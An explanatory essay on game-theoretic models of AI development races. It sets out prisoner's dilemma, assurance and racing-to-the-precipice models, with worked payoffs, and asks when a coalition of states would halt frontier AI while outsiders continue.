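# Game-Theoretic Models of AI Races Between a Halting Coalition and Outside Developers

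## The situation the models describe and the game theory needed to read them

Game-theoretic models of AI races are small mathematical descriptions of a competition in which developers, or the states behind them, each decide how fast to build more capable AI when speed brings both advantage and danger. Most of them describe a race that everybody has joined. They can also help analyze a case in which a group of states (the coalition) agrees to stop advancing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, while other states or companies (the outsiders) stay out of the agreement and may keep going. The question is then when each coalition member still prefers to halt, knowing that an outsider may be first to reach superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. The usual reason for wanting a halt is doubt that anyone could control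 such a system.

No halting coalition exists, but proposals for restraint have accumulated since October 2025. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published that month, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for it. The statement had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty for a halting coalition led by the United States and China. In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario called Plan A, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

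In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also called for slower capability gains, and within nine hours Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Governments have been more reserved. Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A few days later American technology leaders met President Trump at the White House, and Basu summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

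The standard objection to a halt is that states might all be better off halting together, but each would gain by carrying on, so the agreement would break down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that made this case by pointing to Alibaba. Shortly after the Statement appeared, Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is decent evidence that at least one company intends to race, but it doesn't settle how others should respond. Game theory is a way of working that out.

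### Two players, two choices

The simplest useful model has two players, the coalition and one outsider. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to halt (stop advancing frontier capability) or race (keep advancing it). Each cell in the table lists the coalition's payoff first and the outsider's second.

| | Outsider halts | Outsider races |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition halts** | J, J | E, B |
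| **Coalition races** | B, E | R, R |

A payoff is a number for how good a player judges an outcome to be, taking into account everything it cares about, including security, wealth and the chance of a catastrophe. J is a player's payoff from a joint halt, B (for breakout) is its payoff when it alone races, R is its payoff when both race, and E (for exposed) is its payoff when it alone halts. These values can differ between the two players. For example, an outsider may think a breakout would be very good, while the coalition would think it reckless to race alone.

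Suppose both players rank the outcomes B, J, R, E from best to worst and score them 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the outsider halts, the coalition gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting. If the outsider races, the coalition gets 2 by racing and 1 by halting. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest score, given what the other does. Racing is the coalition's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant choice, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. The same is true for the outsider, so both race and get 2 each, although a joint halt would have given them 3 each.

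That result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If only the coalition stopped, its payoff would drop from 2 to 1. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Roussel and colleagues find conditions in their model under which mutual racing is the only equilibrium even when both states accept that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's head start more than ruin.

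The example has a single equilibrium because its players rank the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players instead ranked J above B and kept the rest of the ranking the same, they would be in an assurance game, where joint halting and joint racing are both equilibria. Roussel and colleagues illustrate multiple equilibria with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is stable, even though one friend would have preferred the other shop.

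Reading off the conditions cell by cell is worth the trouble, since much of the later argument comes down to them:

- Both halt: an equilibrium if J is at least as large as B for each player.
- Both race: an equilibrium if R is at least as large as E for each player.
- The coalition halts and the outsider races: an equilibrium if E is at least as large as R for the coalition, and B at least as large as J for the outsider.

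People who argue about a halt tend to overlook the last of these, which fits a coalition facing a determined outsider. Restraint by some can be stable without restraint by all, provided the coalition would rather be exposed than join the race. A government might reasonably prefer this if it believed that two developers racing each other would almost certainly lose control of what they built, while one developer working without pressure might not. But this condition is hard to meet, because E includes everything bad about a rival getting there first.

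The table also treats the coalition as one player, so it cannot show whether a member would break out. Showing that requires a table with the member in the rows and the rest of the coalition in the columns. If an outsider is still developing AI, J and B change meaning in this table. J becomes the member's payoff from halting with its partners while the outsider advances, rather than its payoff when everyone has stopped. B changes because breaking out no longer guarantees that the member will be the only developer. A result proved for two states therefore does not carry over directly to a coalition facing outsiders, because the model must also specify what the outsider is doing.

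### The quantities behind the payoffs

Published models build the four payoffs out of more basic quantities, for which their authors use different letters. One set is enough here.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Safety level (s) | The probability that the winner's AI does not cause a catastrophe, bought at the price of speed |
| Winner's advantage (W) | How much worse it is to lose the race safely than to win it safely, from 0 to 1 |
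| Cost of catastrophe (K) | The loss from an uncontrolled AI, measured against a safe win worth 1 |
| Lead | How far the front-runner is ahead, in capability (the gap) or in months (the raw lead) |
| Catch-up time | The months a developer can stand still before its rival draws level |
| Response window (w) | The time in which a discovered advance can still be answered effectively |
| Detection probability | The chance that a secret advance is found within the response window |
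| Arrival probability (q) | The chance that an outsider reaches superintelligence during a halt before the coalition can respond |

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. At W = 0 the loser does as well as the winner, perhaps because the benefits spill over, and there is little reason to hurry. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. A larger W works against a halt because it makes breakout more tempting and exposure more frightening.

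An uncontrolled superintelligence would harm its builder as well as everyone else, so a larger K makes racing less attractive. It also lowers E, because an outsider's accident can still ruin a coalition that has halted. K may exceed 1, in which case the catastrophe is a greater loss than a safe win is a gain.

The last five rows of the table add time, which the two-by-two game leaves out. A real coalition can watch outsiders and change its choice. If it notices one closing in, it can resume work, apply pressure or do something harsher. Whether any of these helps depends on how much time is left when it notices.

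### Cheats, open racers and hidden outsiders

Arguments about halts often run together three different parties, all described as "the other side".

One is the member that cheats, which signs the agreement and then carries on in secret while its partners believe it has stopped. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, asks how Washington would know that Beijing was complying, and how Beijing would know that an American laboratory had not gone on in secret. The cheat's partners think they are collecting J when they are actually at E. The detection probability and what the others would do on finding out restrain the cheat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A raised a difficult version of the problem, in which researchers find an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence, both governments have it, and either could run it without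 the other's knowledge.

An outsider that races openly has promised nothing and hides nothing. Alibaba, which has announced its roadmap, would be such an outsider to any coalition that China had not joined. Inspectors are no use against it, so what matters is the coalition's lead, the outsider's catch-up time and the coalition's means of responding. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They estimate that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before the next developer drew level. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei likewise argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead, because Chinese projects that have not slowed would otherwise pull ahead.

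The third party is an outsider that hides its work. Because it has signed nothing, it has broken no promise and owes inspectors no access. The coalition has to find it and then deal with it from outside. Of the methods Scher and colleagues list for locating AI chips, supply-chain tracking, state intelligence and power-consumption monitoring could work across a border, but mandatory reporting and challenge inspections depend on the consent or jurisdiction of the country concerned.

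A measure that works against one of these parties may do nothing about another. Even excellent inspections inside the coalition don't constrain an outsider that races openly. A two-year lead over the nearest outsider offers some protection, but a member that cheats may start from the same frontier as its partners, so their lead over that member could be close to zero.

### Desirable, stable, reachable

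Comparing J with R shows whether a joint halt would be better for everyone, and comparing J with B shows whether it is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of the difference, a joint halt would be better for everyone but is not an equilibrium. Much of the public evidence bears only on whether a halt is desirable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports an American poll in which 64% of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, but a government could share that view completely and still race.

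Even a stable halt may never come about. In an assurance game, the players can be stuck in the bad equilibrium, each racing because it expects the other to. Knowing that a better equilibrium exists is not enough to change this, because each player also needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. Wagman writes that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too, which is the logic of an assurance game. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, such confidence does not help, because racing is the best choice even when the rival has halted.

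In practice, people mix up these labels. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the AI companies see slowing down as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He then explains that neither of two companies wants to slow alone without some assurance that the other won't exploit it. If assurance would change their behaviour, the payoffs look more like those of an assurance game. Alternatively, the companies may want an enforceable rule with penalties for both. Penalties work differently from assurance, by lowering B until it falls below J.

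### What a model this simple can establish

A stylised model helps identify which conditions matter and the direction of their effects. Roussel and colleagues, for instance, compare a winner-takes-all race with one in which W is 0.7, and find that with the smaller advantage, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as bad (K can be lower) for a mutual pause to become stable. The direction is easy to believe, and readers can check the reasoning step by step, but the exact threshold deserves less confidence because it assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. That figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary a lot. If the risk were lower, K would have to be larger to produce the same restraint.

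Roussel and colleagues state that the theory identifies which outcomes are stable given the players' incentives and doesn't predict what a rival will actually do, so no model of this kind is a forecast. They add that states act on their perception of the danger, which may be far too high or far too low. They also treat self-interest as necessary for a halt but not sufficient, since a halt that suits everyone could still fail if there is no way to verify it.

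They use two players because the computing power and talent needed for superintelligence are so concentrated. This simplification is fair for a contest between the United States and China, but less fair for a coalition containing both, because the outsiders are then by definition the smaller developers that the two-player model leaves out.

A two-by-two table, in which each developer either halts or races, also leaves out intermediate positions such as Amodei's "pacing". Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean stopping model training or technical progress, only giving companies enough time to make their models safe. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legal speed limits but still called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Representing this position requires a model in which developers choose, on a continuous scale, how much speed to give up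 for safety.

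## Safety investment when everyone keeps building: the racing-to-the-precipice model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race in which nobody halts. It was a report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how much speed to give up for precautions. The model is still relevant to a halting coalition because it can be used to work out how careful a racer can be and still compete, and how that caution changes when several racers merge.

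Each of n teams draws a random capability x, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster for everybody with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk, because their AIs never run.

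As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. A disaster is worth 0. Armstrong and colleagues write e for W and call it enmity. At W = 1, a team thinks a careful rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. That view is extreme, but it makes a good test case because competition is then fiercest. The model excludes values of W above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a careful rival's victory.

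µ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. If µ is 10, one point will seldom change the winner, since the teams' capabilities are usually several points apart. If µ is 0.5, the least able team can beat the most able one by being reckless while the other is careful. Risk falls as µ rises, whatever the teams know about each other. µ depends on the technology, and Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to change it beyond steering research towards approaches where risk-taking brings little reward.

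### How careful each team chooses to be

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the teams have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were nearly this uninformed, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it.

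Now let one team shave a small amount ε off its safety level.

- The gain: the team overtakes its best rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/µ, however many rivals there are. Overtaking replaces a rival's win, worth s(1 − W), with the team's own win, worth s. The difference is sW, so the expected gain is εsW/µ.
- The loss: with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to be safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

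In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so sW/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(nW). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra rivals make every team less careful because a team's own carelessness harms it only when it wins. With many rivals it rarely wins, but the gain from reducing safety stays the same.

Under private information, where each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams are more careful because they will probably win and so lose more by being careless. Suppose safety is proportional to capability, s = kx. A team with capability x then wins if all its rivals have less, which has probability (x/µ)^(n−1), and cutting s slightly lets it beat slightly more capable rivals. The gain from this cut equals the loss when kW(n − 1) = 1 − k, which gives s = x/(nW − W + 1), again capped at 1. When W = 1, s = x/n.

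When everyone knows everyone's capability (public information), only the front-runner and its closest rival matter. The front-runner chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up would rather lose than overtake. With W = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.4. If the front-runner chose 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to it and losing only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it would overtake. If the front-runner chose 0.4, the runner-up would have to drop below 0.2 to win, and winning would be worth less than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets from losing. In general, the front-runner's safety level is its lead divided by W.

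The front-runner is completely safe only once its lead reaches W. If it sets s = 1, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under 1 minus the lead, while accepting defeat is worth 1 − W. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking whenever the lead is smaller than W. When W is small, so that losing is tolerable, a modest lead is enough to keep the front-runner completely safe. At W = 1, the lead must be so large that the runner-up could not win even with no precautions.

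Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might draw gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(nW) | 1 − µ/(nW), or 0 if µ ≥ nW |
| Their own capability | x/(nW − W + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(nW − W + 1)) if µ < nW − W + 1; otherwise (nW − W + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's capability | lead/W | 1 − µ/(W(n + 1)) if µ < W; otherwise add (µ − W)^(n+1)/(W(n + 1)µ^n) |

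### Merging four teams out of five

In a race among five teams with µ = 2 and W = 1, each team chooses s = 2/5 if the teams know nothing, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With private information, the winner's capability averages 1.67 and its safety level is a fifth of that, so the risk is 67%. With public information, the average lead is one third, and the risk is again 67%.

If four of the five teams merge and compete against the remaining outsider, n falls from 5 to 2. The table shows the risk of disaster before and after the merger, along with the same comparison for a smaller winner's advantage.

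| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate teams, W = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Bloc of four and one outsider, W = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five separate teams, W = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Bloc of four and one outsider, W = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every column, merging the four members lowers the risk more than halving W does. They no longer compete with each other, so they can spend more on safety even though the outsider is as determined as ever. Armstrong and colleagues therefore think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

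These figures assume that the merged bloc draws its capability from the same range as any single team. Four teams that pooled their researchers and chips would probably do better. If the bloc kept the best of its four members' draws, the public-information risk at W = 1 would be 38% instead of 42%, and if pooling put it a full point ahead of the outsider, the risk would be zero. The risk would also be zero if the bloc fell a full point behind, because the risk here depends on the size of the gap and not on who is ahead, but the outsider would then win.

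Fewer teams usually make the race safer in this model, but adding teams can reduce risk when information is private and µ is large. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a crowded field. At W = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. This effect is small, occurs in a race that is already fairly safe, and disappears when µ is low.

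More recent work with different assumptions mostly agrees that adding competitors intensifies the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give an industry a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety. They find that splitting the pool among more firms shifts it towards speed. Past a critical number of firms, the firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) also finds that each laboratory races harder when there are more laboratories, provided that the danger from the whole industry at a given level of effort doesn't depend on their number.

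### Why knowing more can be dangerous

The values in each row of the table rise from left to right, or at best stay level. This result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, who call it an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true.

At W = 1, the bloc and the outsider both choose complete safety when neither knows its own capability, because each thinks it has an even chance of winning and would risk a good prize by cutting corners. A team that learns its capability is 0.5 expects to lose and has little to protect, so it cuts its safety level to 0.25. A team that learns its capability is 1.8 chooses 0.9, still less than it chose before it knew. When both capabilities are public, even two very able teams will cut safety sharply if their capabilities are only 0.1 apart, and the winner's AI then has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

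In these results, most of the added risk comes from teams learning their own capabilities. For five teams at W = 1, the risk rises from 60% to 67% when each team learns its own capability, and barely changes when they also learn one another's. This is hard to act on, because a government can't easily avoid knowing how good its own laboratories are. A more practical choice is whether to reveal capabilities to rivals, but the effect of doing so depends on the model's parameters. With two teams and W = µ = 0.5, moving from private to public information lowers the risk from 78% to 67%. With the same W and µ = 2, it raises the risk slightly.

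Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to include the luck involved in research. Two states draw capabilities and choose safety levels as before, but a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a number m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is half a point higher wins 62% of the time when m = 1 and 95% of the time when m = 6. As m approaches infinity, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the original model.

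Luck generally makes the race safer, since there is less point in cutting corners if doing so may not change the winner. It also changes how public and private information compare. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (µ = 1.44 and W = 0.9), public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6, and safer below that. This is because the danger under public information comes from two states that are almost level, and even a little luck greatly reduces what either can gain by cutting precautions. Under private information, the danger comes largely from weak states taking a gamble, and luck changes their behaviour more slowly. As in the original model, a race in which states don't know even their own capability is never riskier than one in which each knows only its own.

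So the warning against openness applies only to races that small differences decide. Even in those races, openness adds little, if any, risk in the plotted case. When luck plays no part, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the risk at 49% under both private and public information. Emery-Xu and colleagues advise openness early on, when progress is uncertain, and more secrecy in the final stages of a race. They acknowledge that m is hard to measure, and a coalition that misjudged it would follow the advice for the wrong stage.

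Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues show how the mechanism might work. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented the rushed build-up. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed that the contest was close and spurred the Americans on. But the paper gives only one example for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, which is too few to test the theory. A missile build-up is also quite different from developing an AI that might escape control.

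Two further results in the same paper matter more for a coalition facing an outsider. First, risky tests during the race make the loser dangerous too. If winner and loser contribute equally to the overall risk, W = 1, and neither knows its capability, each chooses half as much safety as in the basic model (unless it would have been at the ceiling), because each now bears the consequences of only part of its own carelessness. Second, states that mind a disaster less take fewer precautions, and a more cautious rival responds by taking fewer too. A reckless outsider can therefore make a coalition that is still racing more reckless.

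The results above concern knowing how capable a rival is, which is different from knowing whether a partner is keeping its promise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that once firms can pause, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In Gan's model, laboratories that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace they would have chosen together, because nobody can get ahead. Real laboratories publish late and withhold some results. Foreign rivals can also read what they publish, which a coalition might consider a reason not to publish.

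### When safety gains turn into speed

In the original model, how much a team must give up to be safer never changes. A coalition that halted would presumably use the time to try to make AI safer, so it matters what racers would do with a safer technology. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, using a model in which two states learn about a dangerous technology over time.

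Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it has a fixed chance of moving up a level. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build or, at level 2, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, deployment carries no risk of disaster. As before, the payoff for a safe loss is somewhere between the payoffs for a safe win and a disaster.

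In their example with W = 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. The outcome depends on the chance of disaster each time a state deploys the most powerful version it can.

- Above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both wait for as long as the gap lasts.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version.
- Below about 17%, both deploy at full power straight away.

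Suppose a safety breakthrough cuts that chance from 18% to 16%. Each full-power deployment is a little safer, but both states now choose to deploy at full power. With the example's other numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 9% to about 17%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation: people tend to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. A larger breakthrough would do better, because once both states are deploying at full power, they can't add any more risk, and any further safety improvement lowers the chance of disaster.

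It is doubtful that safety research would often backfire like this. In a related model by Trager, Stafford and others, competition also reduces the benefits of safety research, sometimes to nothing. But Modeling Cooperation, which helped turn that model into an interactive tool, writes in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that an actual increase in total risk is highly unlikely in practice because it requires quite restrictive assumptions. The safer conclusion is that racers will offset part of any safety gain by moving faster. A halting coalition that publishes its safety research should not expect the outsider to use all of it to reduce risk.

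Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the earlier model about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two well-informed teams are most dangerous when they are level. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the race can be more dangerous when one team lags. If W is high and even a crude version of its technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard deploys that version despite the risk. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one of their examples, this cuts the chance of disaster at each such attempt from 11% to 1%. If W is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links the danger to lagging. An outsider gaining on a coalition could therefore become either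 more or less reckless, depending on how much it minds losing and how good its second-best technology is.

When W is low enough, both states wait until the technology is safe. If two level states both wait, each has an even chance of losing, for an expected loss of W/2. Deploying the weaker version early avoids that loss if it ends the race, but it also risks a disaster. If deploying early has a 12.5% chance of ending the race, including a 1% chance of disaster, it is worthwhile only if 0.125 × W/2 is more than 0.01. So neither state deploys early when W is 0.16 or less.

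### No team can decline to build

During this mutual waiting, the states halt the use of AI but not its development, because they put off deploying the technology while their knowledge keeps growing at the same rate. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that each state enters the race, and they leave the option of staying out to future work. In the original model, even a team that chooses complete safety is still trying to build the AI, and some team always succeeds. The model therefore describes caution within a race and cannot by itself test a halt.

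Testing a halting coalition means adding a choice to stand aside and deciding what the outsider would do without a competitor. If the bloc of four stands aside, the one remaining outsider gains nothing by cutting corners, so in this model it would choose complete safety. The bloc's exposed payoff E would then be 1 − W. At W = 1 this payoff is zero, the same as in a disaster, so the bloc would always prefer to race.

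At W = 0.5, E is 0.5 and whether the bloc races depends on µ. With µ = 2 and public information, racing is worth 0.58 to the bloc, so it races. With µ = 0.5, recklessness counts for more and the race ends in disaster two times out of three. Racing is then worth 0.25, so the bloc would rather stand aside, even though the outsider is certain to win.

That result depends heavily on the outsider being completely safe once it is alone. No amount of safety investment can achieve that while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. If a lone outsider had at best an even chance of keeping control, E would fall to 0.25, and the bloc would gain almost nothing by standing aside.

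## Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

The bloc in the last example stood aside because it would rather be exposed than race. Most modellers assume the opposite, that a state does better to race if its rival is racing. They disagree about whether the state would still race if its rival halted, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or halt too, as in an assurance game.

These games are older than the debate about AI. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950 (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In 1971 Glenn Snyder compared it with the game of chicken as a model of international politics. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 about states that arm to protect themselves and so frighten their rivals into arming too, a problem that is worst when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Katzke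 and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite Jervis's article for the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

### What each ranking means for a coalition

Unlike in the other two games, players in chicken and in a fourth game, harmony, prefer being exposed (E) to joining a race (R).

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | If the other halts | If the other races | Equilibria when both rank this way |
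|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | B, J, R, E | Race | Race | Both race |
| Assurance game | J, B, R, E | Halt | Race | Both halt, or both race |
| Chicken | B, J, E, R | Race | Halt | One halts and the other races |
| Harmony | J, B, E, R | Halt | Halt | Both halt |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the coalition's promise to halt won't persuade an outsider to stop, because the outsider does better by racing whatever the coalition does. The coalition has to change the outsider's payoffs or accept that the race will continue. In an assurance game, an outsider might halt, but only if it trusts the coalition to halt too. Treaties, inspections and a good track record can help build that trust.

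Chicken gets its name from two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the AI version, each player would like to be the only racer but considers a race between the two the worst outcome. Whoever can commit first has the advantage. If an outsider convinces the coalition that it will race regardless, the coalition's best response is to halt and let the outsider win. But both may try to look committed at once, and then both race.

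In the harmony game, halting is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. A coalition with these payoffs would halt even if an outsider raced, without needing an agreement or trust. It would still be exposed, because the outsider may rank the outcomes differently and choose to race.

### How sure the coalition has to be

Suppose a player in an assurance game thinks the other will halt with probability p. Halting is then worth pJ + (1 − p)E on average, and racing is worth pB + (1 − p)R. Halting is at least as good when p(J − B) is at least (1 − p)(R − E). Here J − B is what the player loses by racing when the other has halted, and R − E is what it loses by halting when the other races. Rearranging gives the confidence it needs:

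p ≥ (R − E) / ((R − E) + (J − B))

If J, B, R and E are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the player needs to be 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, sure that the other will halt. If B rises to 2.8, it needs to be 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%, sure. Both are assurance games with the same ranking, but in the second, where breakout is more tempting, a 20% suspicion that the other will race is enough to end the halt. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to judge how robust an agreement would be.

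Let J be a player's payoff when both halt, B when it races and the other halts, E when it halts and the other races, and R when both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, J − B is negative and R − E is positive, so a player races however likely it thinks the other is to halt. In chicken, both differences are negative, so a player halts only if it thinks the other is likely enough to race. If B, J, E and R are 3, 2, 1 and 0, that probability must be at least 50%.

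### The case for a dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, quotes two statements of the opposing view at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a government alarmed enough to worry about safety would also see that a few months' delay might leave it permanently behind. He concluded that breakout would be too easy and too tempting for any treaty to survive. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that nuclear deterrence is a poor precedent because a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, while building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. A state that has halted therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash thinks a halt makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50%.

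Abraham and colleagues turn this trade-off into a formula. Two countries choose between steady and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. On the scale used so far, the first country to develop AGI receives 1 and the other receives 1 − W. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the steady country's chance drops to x, which is below 0.5. If either country accelerates, both also lose an average of c from accidents, misuse and war. For example, a 10% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 2 makes c equal to 0.2.

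A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning rather than losing is worth W. The temptation to break out is therefore (0.5 − x)W. If this is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, steady development by both is also an equilibrium, and the game is an assurance game. Applying the confidence formula to these payoffs gives a threshold equal to the temptation divided by c. With W = 0.8 and x = 0.25, the temptation is 0.2.

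| Cost of acceleration (c) | J | B | R | E | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 | Assurance game | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | Assurance game | 50% |

The RAND report gives a condition under which the race is a prisoner's dilemma but, despite its title, doesn't show that the condition holds. It does show that a country just past the crossover to an assurance game would still need to be almost certain that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself.

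Steady development also differs from a halt in that somebody still builds AGI. If the countries stopped, a lone racer would be sure to come first, and B would be 1 − c. If a joint halt were worth 0.6, the same as joint steady development in the table, c would have to exceed 0.4 to remove the dilemma, twice the earlier threshold. Persuading states to stop is therefore harder in this model than persuading them to be careful, unless they value a world without AGI at more than 0.6.

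Abraham and colleagues also find that the game is not chicken under realistic assumptions, because one accelerating country already causes the whole of c and a second adds no danger. They list the case where two racers are more dangerous than one as an extension. If the second racer increased c by more than the temptation is worth, a country would rather be exposed than join the race.

### What changes when the game runs over time

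In the version played over time, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. It arrives in any given round with a fixed probability, a. In the meantime each country earns something from ordinary AI progress. If each picks one strategy and sticks to it, steady development is an equilibrium when

(a / (1 − a)) × (temptation − c) < interim return from steady development − interim return from accelerating alone

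In the dilemma in the table, the temptation exceeds c by 0.1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, steady development must earn only 0.011 more per round than accelerating alone to sustain an agreement. At a 50% chance it must earn 0.1 more, and at 90% it must earn 0.9 more. Ordinary profits can therefore sustain an agreement while AGI is distant, but not when it is close. It is also doubtful that steady development would earn more, because companies sell each new model as they go.

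The threat of retaliation gives countries another reason for restraint. Suppose both follow a grim trigger strategy, developing steadily until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If all interim returns are equal, restraint holds when c is greater than a times the temptation, because a country that breaks out has better odds for only one round, and AGI probably won't arrive in that round. In the example, restraint holds as long as a is below 50%, even though the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma.

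This result is encouraging, but two of its assumptions fit a halting coalition poorly. The countries return to even odds as soon as the victim retaliates, so a country that cheats keeps no lead from its extra round. The model also holds *a* constant whatever the countries do, so acceleration affects who gets AGI but not the arrival date, which a halt is meant to change.

### The case for assurance

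Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two premises held by supporters of a race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. This requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. The other premise is that states understand the stakes and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises, and a state would have to get through all three to win.

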